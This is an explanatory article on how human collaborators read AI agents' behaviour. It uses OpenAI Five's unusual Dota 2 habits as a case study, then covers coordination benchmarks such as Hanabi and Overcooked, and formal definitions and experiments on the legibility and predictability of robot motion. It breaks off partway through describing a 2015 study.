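# Legibility of AI Behaviour to Human Collaborators: Why Successful Play Can Be Misread

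## How an agent learns to play, and the games that test it as a partner

People who work alongside an AI system have to act on their own interpretation of what it is doing. A player decides whether to follow a computer-controlled teammate into a fight, and a cook in a shared kitchen decides whether to fetch a plate or leave that to the robot. An agent is a program that observes a situation and acts in it, and researchers call its behaviour legible when an observer can infer its goal quickly and confidently from its actions. People can still misunderstand an agent that is very good at its task. A well-known case is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019 and also played on teams with people.

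Even the engineers who build such an agent may be unsure what it is trying to do. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), the technical account of OpenAI Five, notes that some of the agent's actions are obviously useful, such as hitting a badly wounded enemy, but others are harder to interpret. When one of its characters strikes a tower, it can be unclear whether the agent is planning to bring the tower down or just doing as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes the problem from the partner's side. Agents that expect a partner to be optimal, or to be like themselves, can settle on ways of coordinating that "fail to understand and be understood by humans". How these agents learn explains much of the problem.

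### Reward, policy and self-play

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely. The agent has to try actions to find out which ones earn reward, because nobody shows it the right move. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, adds that the reward may come long after the action that earned it. ACM (2025), the computing society that gave the two men its Turing Award, describes reward as a signal about the quality of the agent's behaviour. In practice, it is a single number at each time step.

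Training changes the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has observed. A policy can be as simple as a lookup table. In OpenAI Five it is a neural network with about 159 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which takes in the history of observations and returns a probability for each available action. If an action tends to bring low reward, training shifts the parameters so that the policy picks something else in that situation. The parameters contain no written reason for a move, so a teammate has to work out the reason from the agent's behaviour.

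The quantity that training pushes up is the expected total of reward over time, usually with a discount:

*J* = E[ *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … ]

Here *r* with a subscript is the reward at that step, E means the average over the many ways a game can go, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. γ affects how distant a reward can be and still influence what the agent does. In one training run of OpenAI Five, OpenAI (2018) raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which increased the delay at which a reward loses half its weight from 46 seconds to five minutes. With the longer horizon, giving up gold now for control of the map later can be worthwhile. A teammate sees the loss of gold immediately but may not see the benefit for minutes.

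An agent's designers decide what earns reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, advises them to reward "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A chess program should get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing for capturing pieces, since otherwise it might learn to capture pieces even when that loses the game. Whether a teammate can understand the agent's play is part of the "how", so two policies that win equally often earn the same reward for winning, even if a teammate can follow only one of them.

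OpenAI's team departed from this advice because a game of Dota 2 takes the agent through roughly 20,000 decisions, and a win at the end gives little indication of which ones helped. So the designers also rewarded things that human players generally agree are good. Berner and colleagues list the rewards. A win gave every hero (player's character) on the team 5 points, and the fall of an enemy tower gave each of them between 2.25 and 4.5. A hero lost 1 point for dying and gained 0.006 for each unit of gold it collected. None of the list's 21 entries concerns whether a teammate could tell what a hero was about to do.

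The nearest thing to teamwork in this reward is a setting that the designers named team spirit, written τ. If ρ is what a hero earned by itself and ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes on its team, the hero's final reward is

*r* = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

At τ = 0 each hero keeps its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five share equally. The designers raised τ during training so that heroes learned to fight before they learned to fight for the team. Although the heroes shared reward, their networks had no explicit channel for communicating with each other.

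A reward for winning can indirectly favour readable play, but only if the teammates in training misread moves the way people do. If such a teammate misreads a move and the team loses the fight, everyone's reward falls, and training should then steer the policy away from similar moves. OpenAI Five learned by self-play, with copies of itself as partners and opponents. It began with random actions and played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions. Replicas of one network controlled all five heroes on a team. OpenAI wrote in April 2019 that the training was only about beating other bots. The agent therefore faced no penalty for habits that only a copy could interpret.

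In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent that plans for its opponent's strongest reply loses nothing if the opponent plays a weaker one. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human errs. When the two players share the reward, expecting good play can badly hurt the result. An agent that counts on the human's help to reach 8 points gets only 1 when the human makes a different move.

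### Dota 2, Hanabi and Overcooked

In Dota 2, two teams of five compete, and each player controls one hero with its own abilities. The teams have bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the other side's ancient, a large structure inside the base. Three paths called lanes connect the bases, with defensive towers along them. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march steadily down the lanes. Killing creeps and enemy heroes brings gold, which buys items, and experience, which raises a hero's level and improves its abilities. Players can't give each other gold, so it matters who collects it. By custom, a team lets its "core" heroes take most of it, because they start weak and grow strong, while "support" heroes take less and help the cores. Each side sees only the ground near its own units and buildings. A match lasts about 45 minutes.

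A hero that dies reappears at its base after a timer runs out. WIN.gg's *How does buyback work?* explains that the player can skip the wait by paying gold, which is called buyback. The price depends on the hero's net worth, roughly the combined value of its gold and items. Valve's *Product Update*, a patch note from the game's publisher, set it at 100 gold plus a thirteenth of net worth. The fixed part later rose to 200, so buying back a hero worth 5,000 costs about 584 gold. According to Dotabuff's *Let's Talk About Buybacks* (2021), the player then has to wait eight minutes before buying back again, and the hero's next death lasts 25 seconds longer. Players long thought of buyback as a last resort. It uses gold that could have bought items, and teammates who see one will probably judge whether it was worth it at that moment. In OpenAI Five, the learned policy came to decide whether to buy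 back, while hand-written scripts chose which items to buy.

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who win or lose together. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed it as a test for AI because the game depends heavily on understanding why a partner did something. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card in the stacks, so the maximum is 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's hand except their own.

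On each turn a player does one of three things.

- **Give a hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards in one partner's hand that match it. This uses up one of the team's eight information tokens.
- **Discard a card.** This recovers a token, and the player draws a replacement. A team that still has all eight tokens can't discard.
- **Play a card.** If it is the next one its stack needs, it goes on the stack. If it isn't, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. Under the published rules the loss of all three lives means a score of zero, although many researchers count the cards played up to that point.

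Hints are scarce. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 in a game, and fewer as the number of players grows, which is too few to spell out the colour and rank of all 25 cards it wants to play. Good players therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. Suppose a partner holds a red 1 that can be played now and a yellow 1 that can't. Hinting "1" would point to both cards, but hinting "red" points only to the playable one. The partner still doesn't know the card's rank, but can infer that there would be little reason to hint at it unless it was playable. This inference works only if both players think about hints the same way.

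Overcooked is a commercial video game about cooking in a shared kitchen. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version for research, with two cooks on a small grid. The cooks put three onions into a pot, and the soup takes 20 time steps to cook. One of them then has to put it in a dish and carry it to the serving area, which earns both cooks 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with the object in front of it. The score is the total after 400 steps.

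These rules are far simpler than Dota 2's, and the difficulty comes from working with the other cook. The kitchen in the layout *Cramped Room* is so small that the two cooks easily get in each other's way. *Forced Coordination* separates them, so that neither can produce a soup alone. In *Counter Circuit*, passing onions across the counter is better than carrying them round it, but both cooks have to realise this. Carroll and colleagues also describe a failure that involves no collision. One pot holds finished soup and another still needs an onion. The human is well placed to add the onion and the agent to deliver the soup, but the human seems to be heading for a plate. An agent that assumes the human will act optimally expects them to add the onion, so it keeps walking towards a plate too, and neither of them adds the onion.

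### Judging a partner

The obvious way to judge an agent as a partner is by the team's score, such as games won, points out of 25 or soups delivered. This score is easy to record and hard to dispute, but it doesn't separate the agent's individual skill from its coordination with people. Carroll and colleagues caution that a mixed team of people and AI agents may do well at Dota 2 because of the agents' individual abilities, with little coordination between them and the people. Researchers therefore also collect teamwork ratings, which are the scores that human partners give the agent on a questionnaire. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) treats the cooperation score and the participants' evaluations as separate measures. OpenAI's 2019 description of people playing beside OpenAI Five relies on testers' impressions, which are closer to teamwork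 ratings than to team scores.

Ratings can also mislead, because someone can feel that they understood an agent and be wrong about what it was doing. Neither number directly measures legibility. To measure it directly, an experimenter would have to ask observers what the agent is trying to do and check their answers.

The test result also depends on who the partner is. *J*(π¹, π²) is the expected score when one player follows policy π¹ and the other follows π². Self-play trains a pair of policies to maximize *J*, and a self-play test scores that same pair. If two laboratories separately train pairs A and B, a cross-play test takes one player from each pair and measures *J*(π¹ from A, π² from B), so each agent plays with a partner it did not have in training.

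The two tests can give very different results. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy game. Two players face ten identical levers, and each pulls one without consulting the other. They get 1 point if they pick the same lever and nothing otherwise. A pair that trains together can settle on one lever and score 1 every time. Players from separate training runs have no shared choice to rely on, so their levers match with a probability of one in ten. Self-play gives 1 and cross-play gives 0.1 on average, though neither player lacks skill. Programs for chess or two-player poker don't have this problem because, as Bard and colleagues note, the equilibria of such games are interchangeable. A player can follow one equilibrium while its opponent follows another, and neither is worse off for the mismatch.

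*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of cross-play. In the first, partners come from the same training method and differ only in their random starting conditions. In the second, they come from different methods. The second is probably harder, since agents trained by the same method may share its quirks.

Hu and colleagues introduced the term zero-shot coordination for the task of working with a new partner from the first game, with no chance to practise or agree on signals. In their formal version, the designers may agree in advance on a learning method but not on strategies, and the policy stays fixed once play begins. This separates the task from ad-hoc teamwork, in which an agent usually learns about its partners during play. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) also rules out any record of how the partner group behaves.

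The definition of zero-shot coordination doesn't fit human partners well, because it assumes that the partner has also prepared for strangers by the same sort of reasoning. People instead bring habits from other games and from real kitchens. Researchers still use zero-shot coordination as a benchmark for human-AI teams, and a good cross-play score is some evidence that an agent doesn't depend on a partner from its own training run. But experimenters need to test the agent with people to find out whether a person could follow its play.

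## OpenAI Five in Dota 2: winning play that people misread

Some people played against OpenAI Five, some commented on its games, and some played on its team. The three groups saw different things, but later writers have sometimes failed to distinguish their reactions. Most of the well-known complaints and puzzles come from opponents and commentators.

### Ten months of self-play

The version that beat the world champions came out of a single training run, which lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. Berner and colleagues count 180 days of that period as training, because restarts and reversals took up the rest. According to OpenAI's announcement of April 2019, the agent had played about 45,000 years of Dota, or 250 years per day. More than twenty times during training, the engineers moved the learned parameters into an altered network or a new version of the game, so that they didn't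 have to start again from random play. They called this procedure surgery. One of these changes, in December 2018, gave the policy control of buyback, which a script had handled until then.

Five copies of one network make unusually well-matched teammates. They follow the same policy and receive almost the same data, including every visible unit at every step, whereas a person has to click around the map to find things. In the final version, each copy could also use part of the other four's processed observations, which gave them something close to a communication channel. The inputs that differ between copies include what each hero did last. Berner and colleagues did not test whether this pooling mattered, and they suspect it may not have. A person who takes one of the five places is left out of the pooling and doesn't follow the shared policy.

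The designers raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1 over the run. By the end, heroes shared all rewards equally, so when one died, it and each of its teammates lost a fifth of a point, instead of the dead hero losing a whole point. A hero therefore lost no more reward by dying to save a teammate than it would have lost if the teammate had died.

### The match against OG and the public Arena

In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost to two professional line-ups at The International, the game's world championship. It then won ten private games in a row against three professional teams. On 13 April 2019, it played a best-of-three match against OG, the reigning champions. OG opened with an unorthodox line-up. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, the team hoped to exploit the agent's supposed trouble with early surprise attacks and randomness. Vazquez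 (2019), in *A.I.-Powered Dota 2 Team Beats World Champions, Now Taking On Challengers*, describes the first game as mostly back-and-forth. The agent won that game in 38 minutes and the second in 21.

The match used a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without the items that let a player control several units at once. OG was also no longer the strongest team in the world. The AI researcher Irpan noted at the time that one ranking placed OG eleventh, but didn't think this mattered much because OpenAI Five had beaten several other professional teams.

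Five days later, OpenAI opened the agent to the public in an event called the Arena. Berner and colleagues wanted to know whether creative or unusual play could beat it consistently, which a single match against champions can't show. Between 18 and 21 April, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. The agent won 7,215 of them (99.4%), and 29 teams shared the 42 human wins. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten of those. The first human win came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*.

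In 3,140 of the agent's wins, the humans left before the end, some of them right after a bad hero selection. Berner and colleagues counted these as wins because the agent never abandons a game, though they acknowledge that a few people may have left for technical or personal reasons. Without the abandoned games, the agent still won 4,075 out of 4,117, or 99.0%. Excluding them barely changes the estimate of the agent's strength, but many opponents saw only part of a game.

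The Arena also had a cooperative mode, in which people played on the agent's side. It was the more popular of the two, with 35,466 games, almost five for every competitive one. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* gives 18,689 participants for the cooperative mode and 15,019 for the competitive one. OpenAI had switched learning off for the event, so the agent couldn't adjust to its new partners over the weekend. (Packt Hub (2019) reported that the bots kept learning during the Arena, which is wrong.)

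### Habits that looked like mistakes

Dotabuff analysed the two OG games and judged that OpenAI Five had mostly converged on the tactics that human players had worked out over 15 years. This resemblance probably made its play easier to misread, because viewers who recognise most of the moves will tend to assume the rest also mean what they would mean from a human player.

Berner and colleagues report that the agent's style moved closer to human play over time. Early in training it sought large group fights instead of building up resources, so it either won in under 20 minutes or lost slowly in over 45. Later it learned to avoid fights and collect gold when it was behind. They warn that playstyle is hard to analyse rigorously. Their description summarises comments from human players and includes no counts of how often the agent did any of these things.

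The buybacks drew the most attention. From about level nine, Dotabuff observed, the agent paid gold to revive most of its heroes as soon as they died, often for no visible reason. A revived hero might teleport to a healing shrine and then collect gold from the monsters between the lanes. In a human player this usually signals "tilt", or frustration that impairs judgement. The player has spent gold in anger and will have no buyback left for an important fight.

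Dotabuff interpreted the same behaviour differently when the agent did it. Dead heroes don't collect experience, so the quick revivals protected the team's lead in experience. They also let the team keep pushing creeps towards the enemy base and have all five heroes ready for a fight. The buybacks were fairly cheap because no hero on the team was much richer than the rest. By the formula in the patch notes, a hero worth 10,000 gold pays about 385 gold more for a buyback than one worth 5,000.

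This is a reasonable account of what the agent gained, but it rests on watching two games that the agent was also winning for other reasons. Nobody seems to have compared the agent with a version that saved its buybacks. Its skill rating rose faster from around the time the policy took over the decision, but Berner and colleagues made a major game update at about the same time, and they rated older versions of the agent on a version of the game they hadn't trained for. When they first let the policy control buybacks, all at once, it did worse than the script, and the agent began adapting its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buybacks. They then phased in the change over a growing share of the training games. The final habit was therefore the result of a good deal of training, but that doesn't mean every instant buyback was correct. Irpan thought that early buybacks might have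 value, or that the bot might be "just playing weird".

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, explained that the agent generally favours tactics with short-term benefits, Player.One reported. That may be true of its style, but it doesn't follow from how the agent discounts future rewards. By the end of training, the designers had extended its horizon, the span of game time over which future rewards still count substantially, to 14 minutes. The eight-minute wait for the next buyback is well within that horizon.

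The list of rewards suggests another contributing cause of the buybacks. A hero kept its reward for collecting gold even after spending the gold, so paying for a buyback didn't directly lower its score, and being alive let it earn more. The expense could lower the score only through later effects, such as losing a fight for lack of an item. Berner and colleagues say the shaped reward probably influenced the playstyle, but they don't link it to the buybacks.

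The second habit was spreading gold across the team. Human teams customarily leave most of their gold to the cores, so a support that takes a lane's gold looks greedy or careless. Dotabuff found that in the OG games the agent's heroes had much more even gold and levels than people are used to, and the team's total was generally higher than OG's. For the first 15 to 20 minutes, any of the five could lead an attack. OG's support player Jesse Vainikka (JerAx) said in LiquidDota's *Jerax Interviewed after playing OpenAI* that shutting down one player isn't enough when everyone has items. With team spirit at 1, a unit of gold earned the same reward whichever hero collected it, so the reward gave no hero a direct reason to leave gold for others or to hoard it.

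Berner and colleagues write that the agent came to concentrate resources in its strongest heroes, as people do. This is compatible with Dotabuff's account, because their comparison is with the agent's own early play, while Dotabuff's is with professional teams. Dotabuff also saw the gap between heroes widen as a game went on, though never as far as on a human team.

It is unclear whether sharing resources evenly would work in the full game. Readers who replied to Dotabuff's article argued that the 17 available heroes happened to suit a team that fights together early. Some of the missing heroes can clear waves of creeps and hold a tower for a long time, which would give a traditional core time to build up gold. The Arena couldn't settle this because it used the same 17 heroes.

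The agent also moved its heroes between lanes constantly, whereas people assign heroes to areas of the map and reassign them only now and then. Its heroes began looking for openings elsewhere from about level three, and cores moved as readily as supports. Dotabuff explains the logic with an example in which two heroes face two in each of two lanes. If one teleports across, the second lane becomes three against two, and a kill there is likely to bring in more than the teleport cost. The partner left behind collects all the experience in the first lane, so the team as a whole loses little. The habit developed even though the training reward penalized heroes for straying from a randomly assigned set of lanes, a penalty the designers had added because earlier agents tended to gather all five heroes in one lane. None of these accounts records how human partners reacted to being left, but someone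 who expected company in the lane could easily take it for desertion.

Human players tend to save a healing item, or an ability that takes minutes to recharge, in case a better moment comes. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five used both more readily. A teammate could read this as panic or waste, and might later count on an ability that is unavailable. Using them readily keeps them from sitting unused until the game ends, though no one has measured how much this helped. Part of the explanation is that a script, not the policy, bought the agent's items. For much of the game, it replaced standard supplies whenever the agent used them up, so the agent had less reason to save a healing item than a person, who has to decide each time whether to buy another.

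Finally, the agent attacked with badly hurt heroes, when human players tend to become cautious. Berner and colleagues thought it was very good at judging when such an attack was worth the risk. Opponents had remarked on its aggression as early as August 2018, when a weaker version beat a team of former professionals and commentators. In PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, the player Fogged says that most teams walk up to a fight and wonder whether they are the stronger side, while the agent would instantly start attacking. His teammate Merlini recalled an attack close to the defending side's tower just as the first creeps met, which rarely happens in normal play. Attacks that look reckless in a person can be fairly safe for an agent that receives the exact health of every visible unit several times a second.

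### Reading too much into a strange move

A person who takes an instant buyback for frustration underrates the agent, but JerAx said that OG's players overrated it. They believed that it did everything well, so they overthought. When it attacked, they naturally assumed that "it must know something that I don't", and realised only afterwards that the move may not have been so clever. He thought OG would have done better to concentrate on its own game. He also said that the constant pressure made it hard to talk to his teammates about what to do, so they had little chance to correct a wrong reading together.

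JerAx had good reason to suspect that some of the strange moves were simply bad. PC Gamer describes a moment in August 2018 when an opponent blocked a hero's path with Fissure, an ability that raises a wall, and the hero just stood there. The agent also placed wards (items that reveal part of the map) where they did little good, which OpenAI's staff acknowledged as a weakness. Berner and colleagues report that the later agent still struggled with the geometry of the Fissure wall, and therefore set a low value on Earthshaker, the hero with that ability. After the OG match, N0tail, another OG player, said that the agent's handling of vision had flaws a team could exploit. He expected OG to win reliably if it could play 50 games.

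The OpenAI Five policy that beat OG was a long way from the best possible play. While investigating a bug, a member of the OpenAI team replaced 128 of the network's learned parameters with zeros, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original. In a two-month run that began in May 2019, OpenAI trained a new agent from scratch, which won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five's record is good evidence that its habits worked well together, but an opponent can't infer from it that any particular odd move was wise.

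The agent's estimates of its chances of winning confused people in a similar way. About 18 minutes into the first game against OG, it killed three enemy heroes in a row, gathered its own heroes in the middle lane and estimated in the chat that its chance of winning was above 95%. The crowd laughed. *The OpenAI Five* recounts that one commentator called it an even game from the human perspective, and the other agreed that it didn't look one-sided. OpenAI wrote of the earlier matches in August 2018 that the agent's predictions surprised the human observers too.

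JerAx accepted that the 95% figure meant something, but didn't think it measured OG's chances. The agent "looks at itself playing itself", he said, and OG's real chances were significantly better than 5%. The way OpenAI produced the figure supports the first half of this. A small additional network was trained on self-play games to predict the winner from the agent's internal state. For the last stretch of a game, its training target was the actual result, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. For any earlier stretch, the target was its own prediction at the end of that stretch, so the result also came to influence predictions for earlier parts of the game. Because the network never trained on games against humans, 95% was strictly an estimate of how often the agent would win from that position against a copy of itself.

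The hero selection before the game shows how this could go wrong. The agent used the same predictor to draft, and after OG's first pick it raised its estimate of its chance of winning from 52.8% to 65.1%. It rated OG's fourth pick, Riki, as the best available. But Berner and colleagues note that people play Riki very differently from the agent, so its estimate assumed a way of playing Riki that OG wasn't going to use.

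The second half of JerAx's claim is harder to judge. An estimate based on games between equals should be too low when the opponent is weaker than the agent, and the agent had won its last ten games against professionals. The estimate could be too high if people have good responses that copies of the agent never try. JerAx suggested one such response, saying that human teams facing a stronger side avoid the big fight and spread out to attack several places at once. OpenAI reported that a predictor from the separately trained successor came to give much the same figures for this game, but that predictor had also learned only from self-play, so the agreement doesn't show that the figures are accurate against people. A proper test would count how often the agent won across many games against people in which it had announced a 95% chance of winning. The agent won this game about 20 minutes later,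 but a single win is compatible with both a 95% chance and a 70% chance.

### On the same team

At the OG event, OpenAI also showed a cooperative match in which Dota 2 personalities played alongside bots. Each team had three bots, according to WIN.gg, leaving two places for people. OpenAI hadn't trained the agent to play with humans. Its staff had considered such a match for The International in 2018 but assumed it would need dedicated training, so they were very surprised at how well the existing agent coped. Engadget's *AI defeated a top-tier 'Dota 2' esports team* reported that the agent could learn from its human partners' play styles. OpenAI didn't claim this in its announcement, where it described an agent that had trained entirely with copies of itself and also happened to work when it controlled only some of the heroes.

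OpenAI's testers said they felt supported by the bots, learned from playing beside them and generally had fun. The one named player quoted in the announcement is the commentator Sheever. She said her bot teammate, playing the hero Viper, "gave his life for me at some point". She imagined it thinking that she must know what she was doing, though she didn't. "He believed in me", she said, adding that she didn't often get that from human teammates.

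Sheever was joking, at least in part, but her remark implies a view of how the agent works, and that view may well be wrong. The policy had only ever had copies of itself as teammates. Those copies usually started fights that were worth starting, so following them in was often right. The agent could have followed Sheever's hero on the same basis, without any estimate of Sheever herself. The shared reward also fits this explanation, since Viper's death lowered its reward no more than her hero's death would have. OpenAI didn't publish an analysis of that moment, so this explanation is a guess too. If it is roughly right, she misread the agent in a way that made her like it more. In a more serious setting, a partner who thinks the agent has assessed and approved her plan might stop checking it herself.

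In his interview, JerAx said that his OG teammate ana has a very personal way of playing. The other four members understand what ana wants and know how to support it, but most other players wouldn't fit with ana so easily. The team had learned this by playing together, whereas people in the Arena had much less time with the agent, an average of two and a half hours according to GamesBeat.

Beyond this, the first-hand record from teammates amounts to only Sheever's few sentences and OpenAI's one-sentence summary of what its testers felt. OpenAI chose both for an announcement of its own success, and does not say how many testers there were or what it asked them. Jonathan Raiman, a researcher on the project, told GamesBeat that the team had hoped the Arena might show meaningful cooperation between AI and humans, but Berner and colleagues analyse only the competitive games. OpenAI's published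 totals for the 35,466 cooperative games include no win rate and no ratings from players.

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues found that people disliked playing Hanabi with an agent trained by reinforcement learning. They add that participants in the OpenAI Five games had expressed similar negative sentiments about playstyles that were "not immediately understood by human players, even though they were successful". They cite two OpenAI pages for this. One is the April 2019 announcement, though in it the testers felt supported and Sheever was touched. The other is a general page about the project, dated December 2019 in their references. Its address now leads to the same announcement, but the page may have been different when they consulted it.

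The claim about understanding is well supported. Commentators and professional opponents found successful play strange, and several said so on the record. The claim about negative feelings has much less support. JerAx spoke of pressure and overthinking, which are unpleasant, but those are complaints about facing a strong opponent, and he came away convinced that there were better ways to play Dota. The surviving comments from people who had the agent on their own team are favourable. There are few of them, and OpenAI selected them all, so they can't show that teammates in general liked or understood the agent, but they don't support the claim that teammates disliked it.

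## Legibility, predictability and explicability: three definitions

A teammate can misunderstand one of OpenAI Five's buybacks in several ways. They may not know what the revived hero is about to do. They may know it is going to defend a tower, but have expected it to wait for the respawn timer and keep its gold. Or they may be wrong about what a buyback costs, so that a sensible purchase looks foolish. Researchers in robotics and planning call these failures of legibility, predictability and explicability, respectively. Their definitions come mostly from settings much simpler than Dota 2, such as a robot arm reaching for a cup, where they can calculate what an observer ought to conclude.

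### Inferring the goal and expecting the path

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) defined motion as legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the correct goal from it, and as predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Earlier work had tended to treat legible motion as a by-product of predictable motion, but they argued that the two properties are different and often conflict.

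These inferences run in opposite directions. Someone who sees a friend pour beans into a grinder infers that the friend wants coffee, while someone who already knows the friend wants coffee expects the beans to go into the grinder. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the difference to handwriting. People try to write legibly when somebody else has to read the result, but a friend who opened their diary would expect their usual handwriting, which may be much harder to read.

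The conflict shows up when a robot reaches for one of two cups that stand close together. Anyone who knew which cup was the target would expect the hand to go straight to it. But for much of the way, a straight reach for the right-hand cup looks almost the same as one for the left-hand cup. If the hand swings out to the right, the observer can rule out the left-hand cup sooner, though few people would expect the swing.

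### From definitions to formulas

A robot needs a model of the observer to calculate either property. Dragan and colleagues assumed that people expect an agent to act efficiently, an expectation psychologists call the principle of rational action. Dragan and Srinivasa cite studies in which even infants showed surprise when an action didn't fit its apparent goal.

The model expresses efficiency as a cost *C*, which is lower for more efficient paths. In most of the paper's examples, *C* is half the squared speed added up over the whole movement, so a straight path has the lowest cost if nothing is in the way. The observer gives each path a probability proportional to exp(−*C*), so paths with a high *C* are unlikely but never impossible.

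Suppose that the robot started at *S* and has reached *Q*. The probability that the observer gives to a goal *G* is then

*P*(*G* | *S*→*Q*) ∝ *P*(*G*) · exp(−*C*(*S*→*Q*) − *V*(*Q*→*G*)) / exp(−*V*(*S*→*G*))

*C*(*S*→*Q*) is the cost so far, *V*(*Q*→*G*) is the lowest possible cost of the rest of the path to the goal, and *V*(*S*→*G*) is the lowest possible cost from the start to the goal. *P*(*G*) is the probability the observer gave the goal before the robot moved. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing each goal's value by the sum over all the candidate goals gives the probabilities.

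The formula comes from Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence. The observer asks how likely a robot heading for *G* would be to begin with the movement seen so far. An exact answer requires adding up every way of completing the path, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate it using only the most efficient completion. The result depends on waste, meaning how much less efficient it is to reach *G* this way than by the best route from the start.

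A path's legibility is the average probability of the true goal *G*\* over the movement, with early moments counting for more:

Legibility = ∫ *P*(*G*\* | path up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

One choice of weight is *f*(*t*) = *T* − *t*, where *T* is the total time. In a ten-second reach, the moment at two seconds counts four times as much as the moment at eight. Predictability is exp(−*C*), where *C* is the cost of the whole path, so it falls as the cost rises.

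An invented example shows how the two scores can differ. A robot is heading for goal A, and the observer initially thinks goals A and B equally likely. The minimum path cost from the start is 10 for either goal. Halfway along the straight path to A, the robot has incurred a cost of 5, and the minimum remaining cost is 5 to A and 5.5 to B. The total would be 10 for A, which equals the minimum, and 10.5 for B, which exceeds it by 0.5. The weights are exp(0) = 1 for A and exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 for B, so *P*(A) is 1/1.61, or about 0.62.

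If the robot takes a path that bows away from B, its cost at the halfway point is 5.4, and the lowest remaining cost is 5.2 to A and 6.6 to B. The waste is 0.6 for A and 2.0 for B, which gives weights of about 0.55 and 0.14 and raises *P*(A) to about 0.80. The bowed path is more legible because the observer can be much surer of the goal at this point. It is also less predictable, because even if the robot finishes at the lowest possible cost, the total is 10.6 instead of 10, which cuts the predictability score by 45%.

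The extra effort the robot spent on the bow cancels out of the comparison between A and B, because the effort so far is the same whichever goal the robot has. A detour can therefore be extremely wasteful and still raise *P*(A), as long as it would be even more wasteful as a way of getting to B.

How much a robot gains by bending its path depends on the layout. Dragan and Srinivasa show that the closer together the goals are, the more the robot has to exaggerate its path. With three goals in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because bending it either way would suggest one of the outer goals.

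### Tests with observers and collaborators

Dragan and colleagues tested whether real observers would show the same conflict. They showed 432 people, recruited online, videos of a character reaching for one of two objects close together. The character was a simulated point, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human whose head was cropped out to hide the gaze. Each character made one reach with a higher predictability score and another with a higher legibility score. Some participants knew the goal, drew the path they expected, and then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

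On average, the predictable reach matched people's expectations better, by 0.8 points. The legible reach led to faster and more accurate guesses, with a combined score for speed and accuracy of 6.75, against 5.73 for the predictable reach. Random guessing would have scored 2.5. Both effects were small, with the type of reach accounting for about 2% of the variation in each score.

The predictability result also failed for HERB, whose legible reach matched expectations at least as well as its predictable one. Dragan and Srinivasa say it held for the human, but their printed *p*-value, 0.28, would not be significant and may be a misprint. They then asked five more people how they expected HERB to move and got five different answers. One thought the robot's hand was so big that it would have to go round the other object. Another expected it to grasp the bottle from above. The formulas depend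 on knowing what observers consider efficient, and for an unfamiliar robot the observers didn't agree.

The formula implies that if a slight bow in the path helps, a bigger one should help more. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa improved the legibility score step by step and found that in some layouts the path would bend without limit. They suspected that as the bend grew, observers would stop trying to work out the robot's goal and start to wonder whether it was broken. So they limited how inefficient the path could be, a constraint they called a trust region, and looked for the limit at which people guessed the goal best.

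They tested seven ceilings on a simulated point robot with two possible goals, and got usable answers from 297 people. Guesses improved until the ceiling reached 40, then levelled off. Contrary to the prediction, they did not get significantly worse, even at 320. But with the highest ceiling, people tended to guess either very early or only at the end, which suggested that the middle of the path confused them. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the path. They were more confident and more often right with a ceiling of 40 than with the straight path or a ceiling of 320. At 320 they also believed much more strongly that the robot was heading for neither goal. The main experiment showed only that more exaggeration stops helping, so the evidence that too much confuses people comes from the follow-up.

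In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had people work with a robot rather than stop a video. Eighteen participants each prepared tea orders with the robot. It fetched one of several coloured cups, and the participant gathered ingredients of the same colour, so identifying the cup early allowed an early start. Each participant worked with three kinds of motion: legible, predictable and "functional", which merely reaches the cup without hitting anything.

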